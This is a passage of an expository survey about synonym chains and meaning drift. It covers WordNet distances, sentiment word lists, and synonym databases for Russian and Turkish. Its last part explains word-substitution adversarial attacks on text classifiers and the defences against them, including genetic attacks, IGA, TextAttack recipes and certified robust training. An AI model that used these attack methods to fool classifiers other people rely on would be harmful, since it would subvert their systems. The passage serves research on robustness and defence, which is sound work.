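|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 349 | 68.19% | 76.72% |
| Evaluation, longer word lists | 667 | 67.32% | 76.38% |
| Potency | 419 | 71.36% | 76.61% |
| Activity | 173 | 61.85% | 78.73% |

EVA classified 238 of the 349 adjectives correctly. The lists contain no neutral words, so guessing would get roughly half right. The measure clearly picks up something about attitude, but it misclassifies 111 words, almost a third.

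The wider band helps because it excludes words that are almost as close to one opposite as to the other. For evaluation, a score of 0.25 means that a word is just one step closer to "good" than to "bad", and one step is a single change of sense. The wider band also means that fewer words are classified, and Kamps and colleagues don't report how many were left. The improvement for activity is hard to compare with the others. "Active" and "passive" are twelve steps apart, so the same band excludes words whose distances to the two differ by up to three steps.

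Kamps and colleagues themselves note that WordNet's original vocabulary was deliberately chosen to include every pair of adjectives Osgood had used, so it is less surprising that the database covers his three factors well.

### Are opposites unusually close?

Kamps and Marx called the short distance between "good" and "bad" striking, and others have repeated the finding as a curiosity about opposites. The distance is evidence about opposites only if it differs from the usual distance between words.

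Short distances are normal in large networks. Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, studied word associations, WordNet and Roget's thesaurus, and found short average paths in all three. They explain that short paths alone are unremarkable, because even a graph whose edges join words at random has them if there are enough edges to connect it. Real word networks differ from random ones by combining short paths with tight local clusters and a few hubs that have very many links. Kamps and Marx made a similar point when they compared their result with Stanley Milgram's small-world studies, which suggested that about six acquaintances separate any two people.

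The figures for English synonym graphs vary widely. The diameter in this table is the distance between the two connected words that are farthest apart.

| Synonym graph | Connected words | Average distance | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moby thesaurus | 30,244 | 3.16 | at least 8 |
| Merriam-Webster | 22,311 | 4.5 | – |
| WordNet 2.0 | 26,095 | 4.84 from "get" | 30 |
| Wolfram's WordData | just under 20,000 | – | 24 |

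In the Moby thesaurus, about 75% of the vocabulary lies within three steps of an average word and 99% within four, according to counts by Motter and colleagues. Opposites four steps apart there would be more distant than most randomly chosen pairs of words.

WordNet has fewer synonyms per word, so its chains are longer. The 4.84 in the table is the average distance from "get" to the other words in the largest component. According to *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context*, "get" is the most central word in the graph, followed by "make", "go", "take" and "run". The average is higher for any other starting word. At the other extreme, "elating" and "well timed" are thirty steps apart.

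By that standard, "good" and "bad" are somewhat closer than usual, but the comparison is rough because the WordNet 2.0 graph doesn't separate parts of speech, while the chain from "good" to "bad" contains only adjectives. The average distance between Kamps and Marx's 5,410 adjectives would be a more natural comparison, but they did not publish it.

The other two pairs make it unlikely that opposites are close as a general rule. The six steps from "strong" to "weak" look fairly ordinary, and the twelve from "active" to "passive" are more than twice the average distance from "get". The number of senses better explains the short chain between "good" and "bad". "Good" has 25 senses and "bad" has 14, so they link to many words and are close to many that are not their opposites. "Neat", for example, is three steps from "bad", one step closer than "good".

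A proper test would compare the distances between all the antonym pairs in WordNet with the distances between unrelated adjectives that have as many senses. Three pairs, chosen because a psychologist had used them, can't settle the matter. A small effect would not be surprising, because opposites apply to the same kinds of things, but the evidence so far doesn't establish one.

Results from other languages are scarce. *Cross Comparison* also examined a Turkish WordNet, which had only 15,491 words and far fewer synonyms per word than the English one. The Turkish word with the most synonyms, *düşünmek* ("think"), had 24, while the English leader, "break", had 98. The largest Turkish component contained just 420 words, and even its most central word, *olmak* ("be"), was an average of 8.32 steps from the others. The greatest distance in the Turkish graph was 32 steps, slightly more than in the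 English graph, which had eight times as many words. With so few links, many Turkish opposites probably have no chain between them. That would reflect how much of the vocabulary the compilers had covered, and wouldn't be evidence that Turkish opposites are further apart in meaning.

### The chain in newer versions

WordNet has changed since version 1.7, and measurements on later versions have mostly concerned the graph as a whole. For *Graphing the English Language*, a personal programming project, Duddu and Lichtstein looked up about 400,000 words in a more recent copy of WordNet. They found a diameter of 22, compared with 30 in the earlier study, and again identified "get", "take" and "make" as hubs. About 260,000 of their words had no synonyms. They did not report the distance between "good" and "bad".

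All four links still exist in the current entries, so the distance from "good" to "bad" is at most four. Open English Wordnet lists 31 other adjectives that share a synset with "good", and HyperDic lists 14 that share one with "bad". No word is on both lists, so the distance can't be two. It is therefore three or four, and it would be three only if some synonym of "good" shared a synset with some synonym of "bad".

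Individual scores are less stable. "Good" now has 21 adjective senses, four fewer than Kamps and Marx counted, while "bad" still has 14. In the 2004 paper, "honest" was two steps from "good" and six from "bad". It now shares a synset with "good", in the sense of a banknote that isn't forged, which puts it one step from "good" and at most five from "bad".

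## Sentiment lists and synonym databases grown by following links

Sentiment programs of the early 2000s used synonym links not only to score words, as EVA does, but also to collect them. A researcher chose a few clearly favourable and unfavourable words, called seeds, and a program added their synonyms, then the synonyms of those, until both lists were long enough. In WordNet, lists grown from "good" and "bad" can meet at "heavy" after only two rounds.

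### Two rounds from 78 seeds

Kim and Hovy (2004), in *Determining the Sentiment of Opinions*, wanted a program to identify who holds an opinion on a topic and whether that opinion is favourable. They started with 34 adjectives and 44 verbs, about half of them positive, and used WordNet to expand the lists. They put each synonym on the same list as the word that led to it and each antonym on the opposite list, though for verbs they used only synonyms. After two rounds they had 5,880 positive and 6,233 negative adjectives, and 2,840 positive and 3,239 negative verbs.

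These totals probably count many words more than once, because WordNet's largest component of adjectives has only about 5,400 members, fewer than either adjective list. Kim and Hovy noticed that "great", "strong", "take" and "get" came up many times on both the positive and negative sides. "Get" and "take" are among the most central words in the synonym graph, so chains from many seeds are likely to pass through them.

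Kim and Hovy considered discarding such words but decided to measure how strongly each word belongs to each side. Their program looks up the word's synonyms and checks how often they occur on the two lists. In the simpler of the two formulas they tried, the strength of a word for category c is

P(c) × (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / N

where nᵢ is the number of times the word's i-th synonym occurs on the list for c, N is the length of that list, and P(c) is its share of all listed words. The other formula multiplies probabilities. It rated "afraid" as almost purely negative, at over 0.99, but "abysmal" as only 0.62 negative and 0.38 positive. Kim and Hovy took this to mean that "abysmal" is more weakly negative, which is hard to believe. The word can also mean "very deep", so the score may reflect a mixture of senses.

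To test the method, they asked people to classify common adjectives and verbs as positive, negative or neutral. The figures below treat positive and neutral as one category, so they measure only how well each method identifies negative words. The ranges cover comparisons with two people.

| Agreement with human labels | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58–59% | 57–59% |
| Original seeds | 68–69% | 73–76% |
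| Half of the human labels added to the seeds | 76–78% | 79–81% |
| Another person | 89% | 85% |

For adjectives, the original seeds did only about ten percentage points better than chance. Adding 231 labelled adjectives closed a good part of the remaining gap, probably because new words were then closer to a word with a known label. The strength scores were less useful for whole sentences, where the best model used only whether each word was positive or negative.

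### Discounting chains that change sides

*Large-scale sentiment analysis for news and blogs* (2007), by three researchers at Stony Brook University, presents a system for tracking how newspapers and blogs write about people and companies. Their patent, *Large-scale sentiment analysis* (Godbole, Skiena and Srinivasaiah, 2011), describes the system's word lists and includes a drawing of four three-hop paths from "bad" to "good" through WordNet synonyms. Kamps and Marx's path has four steps. The difference could come from a later version of WordNet, or from counting the words in between instead of the links.

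Like Kim and Hovy, Godbole and colleagues give a synonym the same attitude as the word before it and an antonym the opposite one. But they also weight each path by its length. The score a word receives from a seed d steps away is proportional to 1/cᵈ, for some constant c greater than 1, and the word's total score is the sum over all the paths that reach it. With c = 2, for example, a path of four steps would count for an eighth as much as a direct link.

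The program then goes through all the paths a second time, using every word's provisional score from the first pass to count how often a path alternates between positive and negative words. It recalculates the scores using only the paths with no more than a set number of these "flips". It also follows only the most common senses of each word, which WordNet lists first.

The flip limit works best on chains that switch repeatedly between praise and criticism. A chain of synonyms that goes from praise to criticism and stays there flips once, so only a limit of zero would exclude it. The provisional scores also come from the same unreliable chains, although summing over many paths should cancel some of the errors.

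In one experiment, more than 18,000 words lay within five hops of the seeds. Their scores formed a bell curve, and Godbole and colleagues discarded the ambiguous words in the middle. They compared the rest with lists compiled by another researcher, Janyce Wiebe, to measure precision (the share of a method's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). Against Wiebe's manually compiled lists, precision was 96% for positive words and 99% for negative ones, and recall was 71% and 81%, respectively. Against her automatically compiled lists, precision was 83–84%, but some of the disagreements came from mistakes in those lists. For example, one negative list contained "agile" and "compassionate".

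Much of this precision comes from leaving difficult words out. In a separate test on pairs such as "competent" and "incompetent", stricter flip limits and heavier pruning also raised precision and lowered recall. Pruning can also introduce bias. For each of six subject areas, the published dictionaries contain equal numbers of positive and negative words, presumably because the program took the same number from each end of the curve. For crime it produced 337 of each, whereas people who compiled a crime list by hand chose 51 positive words and 224 negative ones.

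### Random walks

*Identifying Text Polarity Using Random Walks* (Hassan and Radev, 2010) also combines many paths, but without listing them. Edges in its graph join words that share a synset and connect words to their hypernyms, which name broader categories ("animal" is a hypernym of "dog"). A random walk starts at an unlabelled word and moves from neighbour to randomly chosen neighbour until it reaches a seed. If walks from that word usually reach a positive seed sooner than a negative one, the program labels the word positive.

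The average number of steps from a word w to a set of seeds S is called the hitting time, h(w|S). It is zero if w is itself in S. Otherwise,

h(w|S) = 1 + Σ p(w→v) × h(v|S)

where the sum runs over the neighbours v of w, and p(w→v) is the probability of moving from w to v. The walker takes one step and then has however many steps remain from wherever it lands.

Suppose a word has four neighbours, three positive seeds and one negative seed, and the seeds have no other neighbours. The shortest path to either kind of seed is one step, so counting steps makes the word neutral. A random walker reaches a positive seed on its first step three times out of four. Otherwise it lands on the negative seed and returns to the word on the next step. The hitting time for positive seeds therefore satisfies h = 1 + ¼(1 + h), which gives 5/3. For the negative seed, h = 1 + ¾(1 + h), which gives 7. The program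 labels the word positive, and the large difference between the two times indicates high confidence in that label.

Exact hitting times take too long to compute on a large graph, so Hassan and Radev estimate them from about a thousand walks per word. They tested the method on the General Inquirer lists, which Kamps and colleagues had also used. It classified 88.8% of adjectives correctly, compared with 68.8% for the earlier shortest-path method. The 68.8% excludes words with a score of zero, and would fall to about 61% if they counted as errors.

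The comparison somewhat favours the random-walk method, which used nine-tenths of the General Inquirer's 4,206 labelled words as seeds, while the shortest-path method used only "good" and "bad". With just 14 seeds, random walks still classified 82.1% of words correctly across all parts of speech. This suggests that combining paths helps, but that some of the advantage on adjectives came from having a labelled word nearby.

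Hassan and Radev also varied the maximum length of a walk from 5 to 50 steps. About ten steps were enough for good results, and accuracy hardly changed up to 30. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy fell by up to one percentage point because long walks from ambiguous words could reach a seed of the opposite class. With a lower limit, these walks ended before they reached any seed, and the program ignored them.

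The remaining errors also came mainly from ambiguity, since a word may be favourable in one sense and unfavourable in another, and from words that had very few links. In *A Random Walk–Based Model for Identifying Semantic Orientation*, Hassan, Abu-Jbara and colleagues (2014) added a neutral category for words whose two hitting times are too close together. They also tested label propagation, which spreads labels from the seeds through the graph, and it got 84.8% of adjectives right. So most methods that used many paths and many seeds did much better than a single shortest path.

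### Adding missing links to a dictionary

Sentiment lists only have to separate favourable words from unfavourable ones. A synonym database is harder to get right, because the words in each group are supposed to mean the same thing. "Noble" and "proper" could both go on a list of favourable words, but they aren't synonyms.

Following chains is tempting because dictionaries leave out so many synonyms. Ustalov, Chernoskutov and colleagues (2017), in *Fighting with the Sparsity of Synonymy Dictionaries for Automatic Synset Induction*, tried to fill the gaps in a Russian synonym graph they had built from three dictionaries, with 83,092 words and 211,986 synonym pairs. They reasoned that several short chains should still connect two synonyms that had no edge between them.

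Their program takes each word in turn and looks for pairs of its neighbours that have no edge between them. It counts the paths of an allowed length between the two that don't pass through the original word, and adds an edge if there are at least k. Ustalov and colleagues tried lengths of two and three and values of k up to ten. Only paths of length two gave usable results, and only when k was at least five, so two unlinked words had to share at least five neighbours besides the original word.

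They then used a program called Watset to sort the enlarged graph into synsets, and compared the results with two Russian counterparts of WordNet. Against the larger one, RuWordNet, precision fell sharply and recall hardly improved. Results against the smaller one, YARN, were less bad, but precision still fell when recall rose.

Some of the new edges correctly joined synonyms, such as "show up" and "appear". Others wrongly joined "boss" to "tsar", "cue" to "whip" and "solid" to "correct" (all translated from Russian). Ustalov and colleagues attributed the errors to the rarity of perfect synonyms, which means that each extra word in a chain may break the synonymy. The new edges also made groups larger, and some groups took in words that belonged to neighbouring groups, which left those neighbours incomplete.

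An alternative method did better overall. It merged finished synsets whose word vectors were among each other's ten nearest neighbours, and let each synset merge only once so that the groups couldn't keep growing. It correctly combined several small synsets for "cynicism", but it also merged "zinc" with "cobalt", "magnesium" and "phosphorus". These are co-hyponyms (members of the same category), which word vectors often place as close together as synonyms.

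### Separating senses before clustering

Watset separates the senses of ambiguous words before it clusters the whole graph. It first clusters each word's neighbours by the links among them. The neighbours of "light" would include one set of words about weight and another about colour, with few links between the two sets. Watset would split "light" into two nodes, one for each sense, so a chain could no longer enter by one sense and leave by the other.

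Grouping words into synsets still adds synonym pairs that no dictionary lists, because every two words in a synset count as synonyms. Watset turned the original 211,986 pairs into about 355,000 or 406,000, depending on the settings, which is a modest increase compared with a transitive closure.

The transitivity experiment may have interfered with how Watset separates word senses. Watset finds a word's senses by using the gaps between its neighbours, and the experiment had already added edges between those neighbours. Ustalov and colleagues suggest that a future version could add synonyms only within groups of closely related words.

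### A Turkish graph of 15 million terms

Tosun and colleagues faced the same problems on a much larger scale when they built a Turkish synonym database in 2026. They started with 15 million terms, each with a vector from a language model, and retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours of every term. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.70, which left 1.3 billion candidates. They set the threshold low to avoid missing synonyms, but even a threshold of 0.85 often admits antonyms.

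They therefore trained a classifier to label each pair as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms. Its training data contained 843,000 labelled pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, supplied about 827,000 of them for $65, and the rest came from a Turkish synonym dictionary. They used only dictionary entries with at most two synonyms, which probably excluded many ambiguous words, since these tend to have more.

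| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 76% | 90% |
| Antonym | 91% | 93% |
| Co-hyponym | 93% | 95% |

The classifier finds most antonyms, but almost a quarter of the pairs it labels as synonyms are something else. Tosun and colleagues attribute the lower score for synonyms to the difficulty of telling them from co-hyponyms. They then kept only synonym labels with a confidence above 0.70 and removed pairs that the classifier labeled as synonyms in one order and antonyms in the other. This left 520 million pairs. If 24% of those were still wrong, about 125 million links would be false. The filters should have lowered the error rate, but the paper gives no precision for the pairs that passed them.

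Nearly all the labels came from Gemini, so these figures mostly measure how well the classifier reproduces Gemini's judgments. Tosun and colleagues argue that the classifier's high scores show the labels are reliable, but a classifier can also score well by learning consistent mistakes that recur in the test pairs.

Even if every link were correct, simple chaining would not work. The graph has at least 35 links per term on average, so five steps could reach the whole vocabulary. Grouping terms by connected component would put "hot" and "depression" together, because one link at each step is enough to connect them.

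The clustering rule asks for more than one link. The program goes through the synonym pairs in order of confidence and starts new groups with the strongest. A term t can join a group C only if

(number of members of C that are synonyms of t) / (number of members of C) > 0.51

Suppose a group contains *sıcak* ("hot") and *acı* ("spicy" or "pain"). *Üzüntü* ("sadness") is linked to *acı* but not to *sıcak*, so its ratio is 0.5 and it is not added. In a group of ten, a new term needs links to at least six members.

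The rule limits gradual drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the shades snowy, white, ash-gray, gray, charcoal, black and pitch-black are each linked to the two nearest shades on either side. A group that starts with "snowy" and "white" adds "ash-gray", which is linked to both, and then "gray", which is linked to two of the three members. It stops there because "charcoal" is linked to only two of the four. With links to three shades on either side, the group would grow to six and contain both "snowy" and "black". In general, a group can span roughly twice the distance of a single link.

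At first a term may belong to several groups. The program then assigns it to the group that contains the most of its synonyms, or to the smaller group if there is a tie. *Yüz*, which means both "face" and "hundred", is grouped with other words for "face". The database therefore omits the meaning "hundred", which Watset would record by giving the word two nodes. Tosun and colleagues considered Watset's repeated clustering impractical for a graph of this size.

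The method produced 2,905,071 groups, with a median of three terms and a maximum of 86. Tosun and colleagues take these small sizes as a sign of limited drift. The sizes rule out the giant components that simple chaining produces, but a small group can still contain a wrong pair, and the paper reports no precision for the finished groups. Its sample groups consist mainly of official names, abbreviations and scanning errors, such as variants of the term for "force majeure". About 97% of groups contain no word from a list of 90,000 basic terms. Average group sizes are therefore weak evidence of how the method handles common words with many senses, which cause the most trouble in WordNet.

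### Which remedies stop which kind of drift

None of these studies compares the remedies on the same graph, but their rules and errors suggest what each remedy can do about the two sources of drift and about opposites.

| Remedy | Sense switches | Gradual change | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting depth | Fewer | Less | Excludes only distant ones |
| Requiring several paths | Blocks many | Little effect | Little effect |
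| Separating senses first | Blocks those it detects | Little effect | Excludes those reached through a detected switch |
| Using antonym links | Little effect | Little effect | Excludes known pairs, if used as a veto |

Of the four, only limiting depth directly restricts both kinds of drift, but it is crude. In WordNet, two steps are enough for the sense to change once. Even a single step can go wrong if the seed has many senses, as when a list of negative words grown from "bad" includes "big".

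Requiring several paths is most effective against sense switches, because a switch often depends on one ambiguous word and two unrelated meanings are unlikely to share five neighbours. Words that differ only slightly in meaning share many neighbours, which may be why the false positives in the Russian study tend to be related. For example, a boss and a tsar are both people in charge, and a cue and a whip are both long, thin things to hold. Opposites also share many neighbours in graphs built from word vectors, so requiring several paths does little to exclude them.

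Separating a word's senses addresses the same source of drift more directly, because it removes the point where a chain can switch meanings. Its success depends on how well the program divides the senses. It barely helped Chodorow and colleagues, because Collins mixed several meanings under one sense number. Watset doesn't depend on a dictionary's numbering, but it needs enough links among a word's neighbours to tell the senses apart.

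Antonym links don't stop meaning from drifting. At best they keep certain pairs of words out of the same group, and their effect depends heavily on how a program uses them. To train word vectors from dictionaries and thesauri, *HG2Vec* (Wang and Zaki, 2022) takes random walks along both synonym and antonym links. It divides the words it meets into two lists, switching lists at every antonym link. One walk runs from "acknowledge" to its antonym "refute", then to the synonyms "contradict" and "deny", and then to "grant", an antonym of "deny". "Grant" therefore joins "acknowledge" on the first list.

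Growing word lists by following antonym links assumes that an antonym of an antonym is a synonym, which fails for words with several senses. "Right" is the opposite of both "left" and "wrong", so following the links from "left" to "right" to "wrong" would put "left" and "wrong" on the same list. The method also can't detect a chain that goes from "good" to "bad" entirely through synonyms, because it crosses no antonym link.

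A program can catch that chain only by comparing its two ends. Lists of antonyms are of limited use for this because WordNet omits so many contrasting pairs. The Turkish classifier can judge any pair, but the clustering program only leaves the pairs labelled as antonyms out of the synonym graph. If the classifier correctly labelled "good" and "bad" as antonyms but wrongly linked "bad" to "fine" and "decent", then "bad" could still join a group containing "good", "fine" and "decent", with links to two of the three members. The program could prevent this by rejecting any term that the classifier labels an antonym of an existing member.

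## Attacks that replace a word more than once

A word-substitution attack can follow a synonym chain without the finished text showing it. If the attack replaces "superb" with "good" and later "good" with "decent", the finished text contains only "decent", as if the attack had made a single replacement. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack whose rules seem to permit this. Jia and colleagues based their substitution sets on the same attack, but changed the rules to prevent words from drifting in meaning.

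### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit texts to a classifier and see its confidence in each label, but can't look inside it. They search for replacement words with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps 60 altered copies of a text and makes new ones from those that come closest to fooling the classifier.

To alter a copy, the program takes four steps:

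1. It picks a word at random from the copy, skipping common articles and prepositions and favouring words that have many close neighbours.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and drops any that are more than 0.5 away in Euclidean (straight-line) distance.
3. It uses a language model, which estimates how probable a series of words is, to keep the four candidates that best fit the surrounding text.
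4. It inserts the candidate that most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

Each copy in the first generation has one changed word. If none of them fools the classifier, the program picks pairs of copies as parents, favouring the more successful ones, and builds each child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then changes one more word in the child. The search runs for up to 20 generations, and on film reviews it may change at most 20% of the words.

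The second step allows drift because the program looks up the neighbours of whatever word is currently in the copy, and that word may itself be a replacement. The 20% limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only how many words differ from the original, so a word that the program replaces five times still counts as one changed word.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 film reviews that a neural network had classified correctly, using at most 100 words of each. The attack changed the network's label for 97% of them and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. In one example, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the label changed from negative to positive, although none of the new words would mislead a reader.

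### How far a word can move

Call the vector of the original word v₀ and the vectors of its successive replacements v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_h. Each replacement is at most 0.5 from the word before it. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points, so

‖v_h − v₀‖ ≤ ‖v₁ − v₀‖ + ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + … + ‖v_h − v_(h−1)‖ ≤ 0.5h

With one replacement, the new word is within 0.5 of the original. With h replacements, it can be up to 0.5h away.

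For an example with invented numbers, put six words on a straight line:

| Word | Distance from "superb" | Distance from the previous word |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | – |
| good | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| decent | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| passable | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| mediocre | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| poor | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Every step is within the limit, so five replacements can turn "a superb film" into "a poor film". The final distance of 2.0 is also within the bound of 2.5 for five replacements. If the program measured each distance from the original word instead, it could replace "superb" only with "good". The language model is unlikely to reject the change, because "a poor film" is as natural as "a superb film".

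The bound is a worst case. Real chains can double back, and a second replacement may even restore the original word. But the attack always chooses the candidate that most increases confidence in the wrong label. With a reasonably accurate classifier of film reviews, more negative words will usually increase confidence in the negative label, so an attack meant to make a positive review look negative will tend to keep moving down the table.

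If every vector has length one, two vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart. Counter-fitting tries to push listed antonyms at least that far from each other. A step of 0.5 turns a vector by at most 29 degrees, so three steps turn it by at most 87 degrees and four by at most 116. An attack therefore needs at least four replacements to reach an antonym that counter-fitting has pushed to a right angle.

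### How much drift was there?

The program tests 20 generations, so it could replace the same word up to 20 times, but long chains should be rare. Suppose a review has 50 replaceable words and the program is equally likely to pick any of them. Each word in a child comes from one parent, so each position in the text has a single line of ancestors, and each generation changes one word somewhere in the text. After 20 generations, about 17 of the 50 words would have changed, three of them more than once. On average, fewer than one word per review would have changed three or more times. After ten generations, about nine words would have changed, about one of them more than once.

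By this estimate, roughly 9–18% of the changed words would be two or more steps from the original, and hardly any would have taken the four steps needed to reach a well-separated antonym. The true share could be higher, because the program is more likely to pick words with many neighbours, and selection is more likely to keep copies whose replacements strongly affect the classifier.

It is also unclear whether the original program ever replaced the same word more than once. Alzantot and colleagues mention no rule against it, and Jia and colleagues understood the attack to allow it. But Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, describe the same attack as choosing only words it has not yet changed.

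The version in OpenAttack, a library of attacks on text classifiers, agrees more with Wang and colleagues. It looks up every word's neighbours once, in the original text, and picks an unchanged word as long as one is left. If it returns to a changed word, it takes the new replacement from the original word's list, so no word can move more than one step. Another team wrote this program, so it doesn't settle what Alzantot and colleagues ran, but it does mean that drift may have contributed nothing to the 97% success rate.

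Their study with human raters doesn't settle the matter either. They asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. They report no comparable figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the other 7.7% may reflect ordinary disagreement. Raters could also often recover the sentiment even if one word had been replaced by its opposite, because at least 80% of the words in each review were unchanged.

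The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues took to mean that the perceived difference was small. That seems generous, because 2.23 is about 40% of the way from "very similar" to "very different". Readers seem to have noticed a real change, but they rated whole reviews, so the ratings don't show whether the cause was repeated replacement, poor synonyms or the number of changed words.

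### One replacement, measured from the original

Jia and colleagues gave three reasons for changing the rules. The first was semantic drift, since replacing the same word many times can lose its original meaning. The second was that the original rules make it hard to define what the attacker may do, because changing one word can allow or rule out changes to other words. The third was that the original rules are slow to apply, because the program has to recompute the language model's scores in every generation.

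They fix the substitution set for each position before the attack starts. A neighbour of the original word enters the set only if substituting it into the original text lowers the text's estimated log probability by no more than 5. The language model uses six words of context on either side, whereas Alzantot and colleagues used only one. The attacker may then choose one word from each set, but may not look up the neighbours of a replacement.

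A certificate needs sets like these, because interval bound propagation computes its ranges from a complete list of the words that could appear at a position. If the rules depend on the current text, that list doesn't exist at the start. For example, whether "decent" may appear depends on whether "good" appeared first, and on what the neighbouring words were when the language model checked it.

One could avoid this problem by listing every word within several steps of the original and ignoring the language model. The certificate would still be valid, but much harder to obtain. With eight neighbours per word, a set contains at most nine words after one step, 73 after two and 37,449 after five. Many neighbours would overlap, so the real sets would be smaller, but each additional word can only widen the ranges. The sets would also include words that ought to change the label. With no limit on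 the number of steps, "good" and "bad" would end up in the same group of 19,122 words, according to Jia and colleagues' count.

The fixed sets let them compare three ways of training a classifier. Standard training uses the original reviews. Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each review. Robust training, the method they propose, is designed to keep the worst-case bounds small. They used 1,000 test reviews from IMDB, a film website, and ran the genetic attack for up to 40 generations.

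| Training | Network | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Standard | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | Bag of words | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Data augmentation | Convolutional | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | Bag of words | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Robust | Convolutional | 75.0% | 74.2% |
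| Robust | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

(A bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores their order, a convolutional network looks at short runs of words, and an LSTM reads the text one word at a time.)

The share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker chooses from the sets lies between the two accuracy figures, because the attack can miss a damaging combination and the certificate can fail on a safe review. For the best robust network, this share is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a perfect search of the same sets could lower accuracy by at most another 0.8 percentage points. For the convolutional network with data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

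The certificates also take much less time to compute than the attacks. For the robust convolutional network, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

The results for standard training are the best evidence of how much the attack depends on drift. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 7.9% even though no word could move more than one step, so the attack works very well without repeated replacements. This result is not exactly comparable with the earlier 97%, because Jia and colleagues ran twice as many generations and allowed changes to every word in a review, not just 20%.

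### The same choice as a software setting

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a library that builds attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack has a goal, a source of replacements, a search method and a list of constraints. Two options determine whether drift is possible. One sets whether a constraint compares a new text with the original text or the current one. The other, *RepeatModification*, stops the program from changing a word it has already changed.

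The library includes ready-made recipes for the attacks by Alzantot et al., Jia et al. and Wang et al. All three recipes set a distance limit of 0.5 and let the attacker change at most 20% of the words. The last column of the table follows from the bound above.

| Recipe | Candidates per word | Text used for the language-model check | Changes to the same word | Greatest distance from the original |
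|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 | Current | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 8 | Original | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | No check | Up to 5 | 2.5 |

TextAttack's recipe for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues bans changing a word more than once, so anyone who runs it to study drift will not find any, even though comments in TextAttack's recipe for the stricter attack quote Jia and colleagues' complaint about drift. The recipe measures distance from the current text, which looks like the rule that Jia and colleagues objected to, but each word it replaces is still the original word, so measuring from the original text would give the same distance. The choice of text still affects the language model, because the surrounding words may have changed.

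Morris and colleagues ran the stricter version on an LSTM and fooled it on 73.0% of film reviews, changing 4.0% of the words on average. The ban on drift may not explain the whole drop from 97%, because they also used a different LSTM and only 100 reviews, and they expected the stricter language-model test to lower the success rate. Isolating the effect of repeated changes would require running one attack on one classifier with and without the ban, measuring every distance from the current text in both runs.

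### The case for allowing repeats

Wang and colleagues deliberately removed the limit of one change per word. They argue that an attack with this limit may get stuck, because a replacement that looked best early on may be a poor choice after other words have changed. They also point out that words have different numbers of synonyms, so any fixed number of candidates will be too small for some words. Their attack, the Improved Genetic Algorithm (IGA), can return to a word and look up the neighbours of its current replacement, or restore the original word.

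Some researchers limit how many times an attack can change each word, and say this guarantees that the final word is still a synonym of the original. That would be true if synonymy were transitive, but the meaning can shift with each near-synonym. The limit only shortens the chain, and four steps in WordNet are enough to get from "good" to "bad".

The TextAttack version of IGA allows up to five changes to each word. The probability of picking a word is proportional to the number of changes it has left, which spreads the changes over the text somewhat. When two parents produce a child, each word keeps its count, so the limit still applies.

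Five changes of up to 0.5 each can move a word's vector by at most 2.5. If the vectors have length one, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the distance limit by itself no longer excludes any word. Five steps can then turn a vector by almost 145 degrees. The steps may be larger in practice. TextAttack calls the setting *max_mse_dist*, and "mse" usually stands for mean squared error. If the program compares squared distances, a limit of 0.5 allows a step of about 0.71.

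On film reviews, IGA reduced the accuracy of three ordinarily trained networks to 0.9%. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 7.1%, 2.6% and 1.8%. IGA also combines parent texts differently, so the improvement may not come from changing a word more than once. It cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other.

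Wang and colleagues also report that IGA changes a smaller share of the words. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because a word replaced five times counts the same as a word replaced once. An attack can change fewer words by taking a few of them far from their original meanings. Measuring the distance between each original word and its final replacement would reveal this.

### Choosing replacements from the context

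Not all newer attacks follow synonym links. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that can change the same word more than once without following a chain of synonyms. It hides the word and estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side. The words nearest to that vector become the candidates, and the program picks the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

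The program chooses a replacement without using the hidden word, so a second replacement is no further from the original than a first one would be. But even the first can differ greatly in meaning, because Singh and colleagues place no limit on that difference and many words with different meanings fit the same gap. In their illustration of how the program stores its changes, "green grapes are very tasty" becomes "green apples are highly tasty". "Grapes" and "apples" are co-hyponyms, and the change makes the sentence about a different fruit. "Good" and "bad" would fit a gap before "film" equally well.

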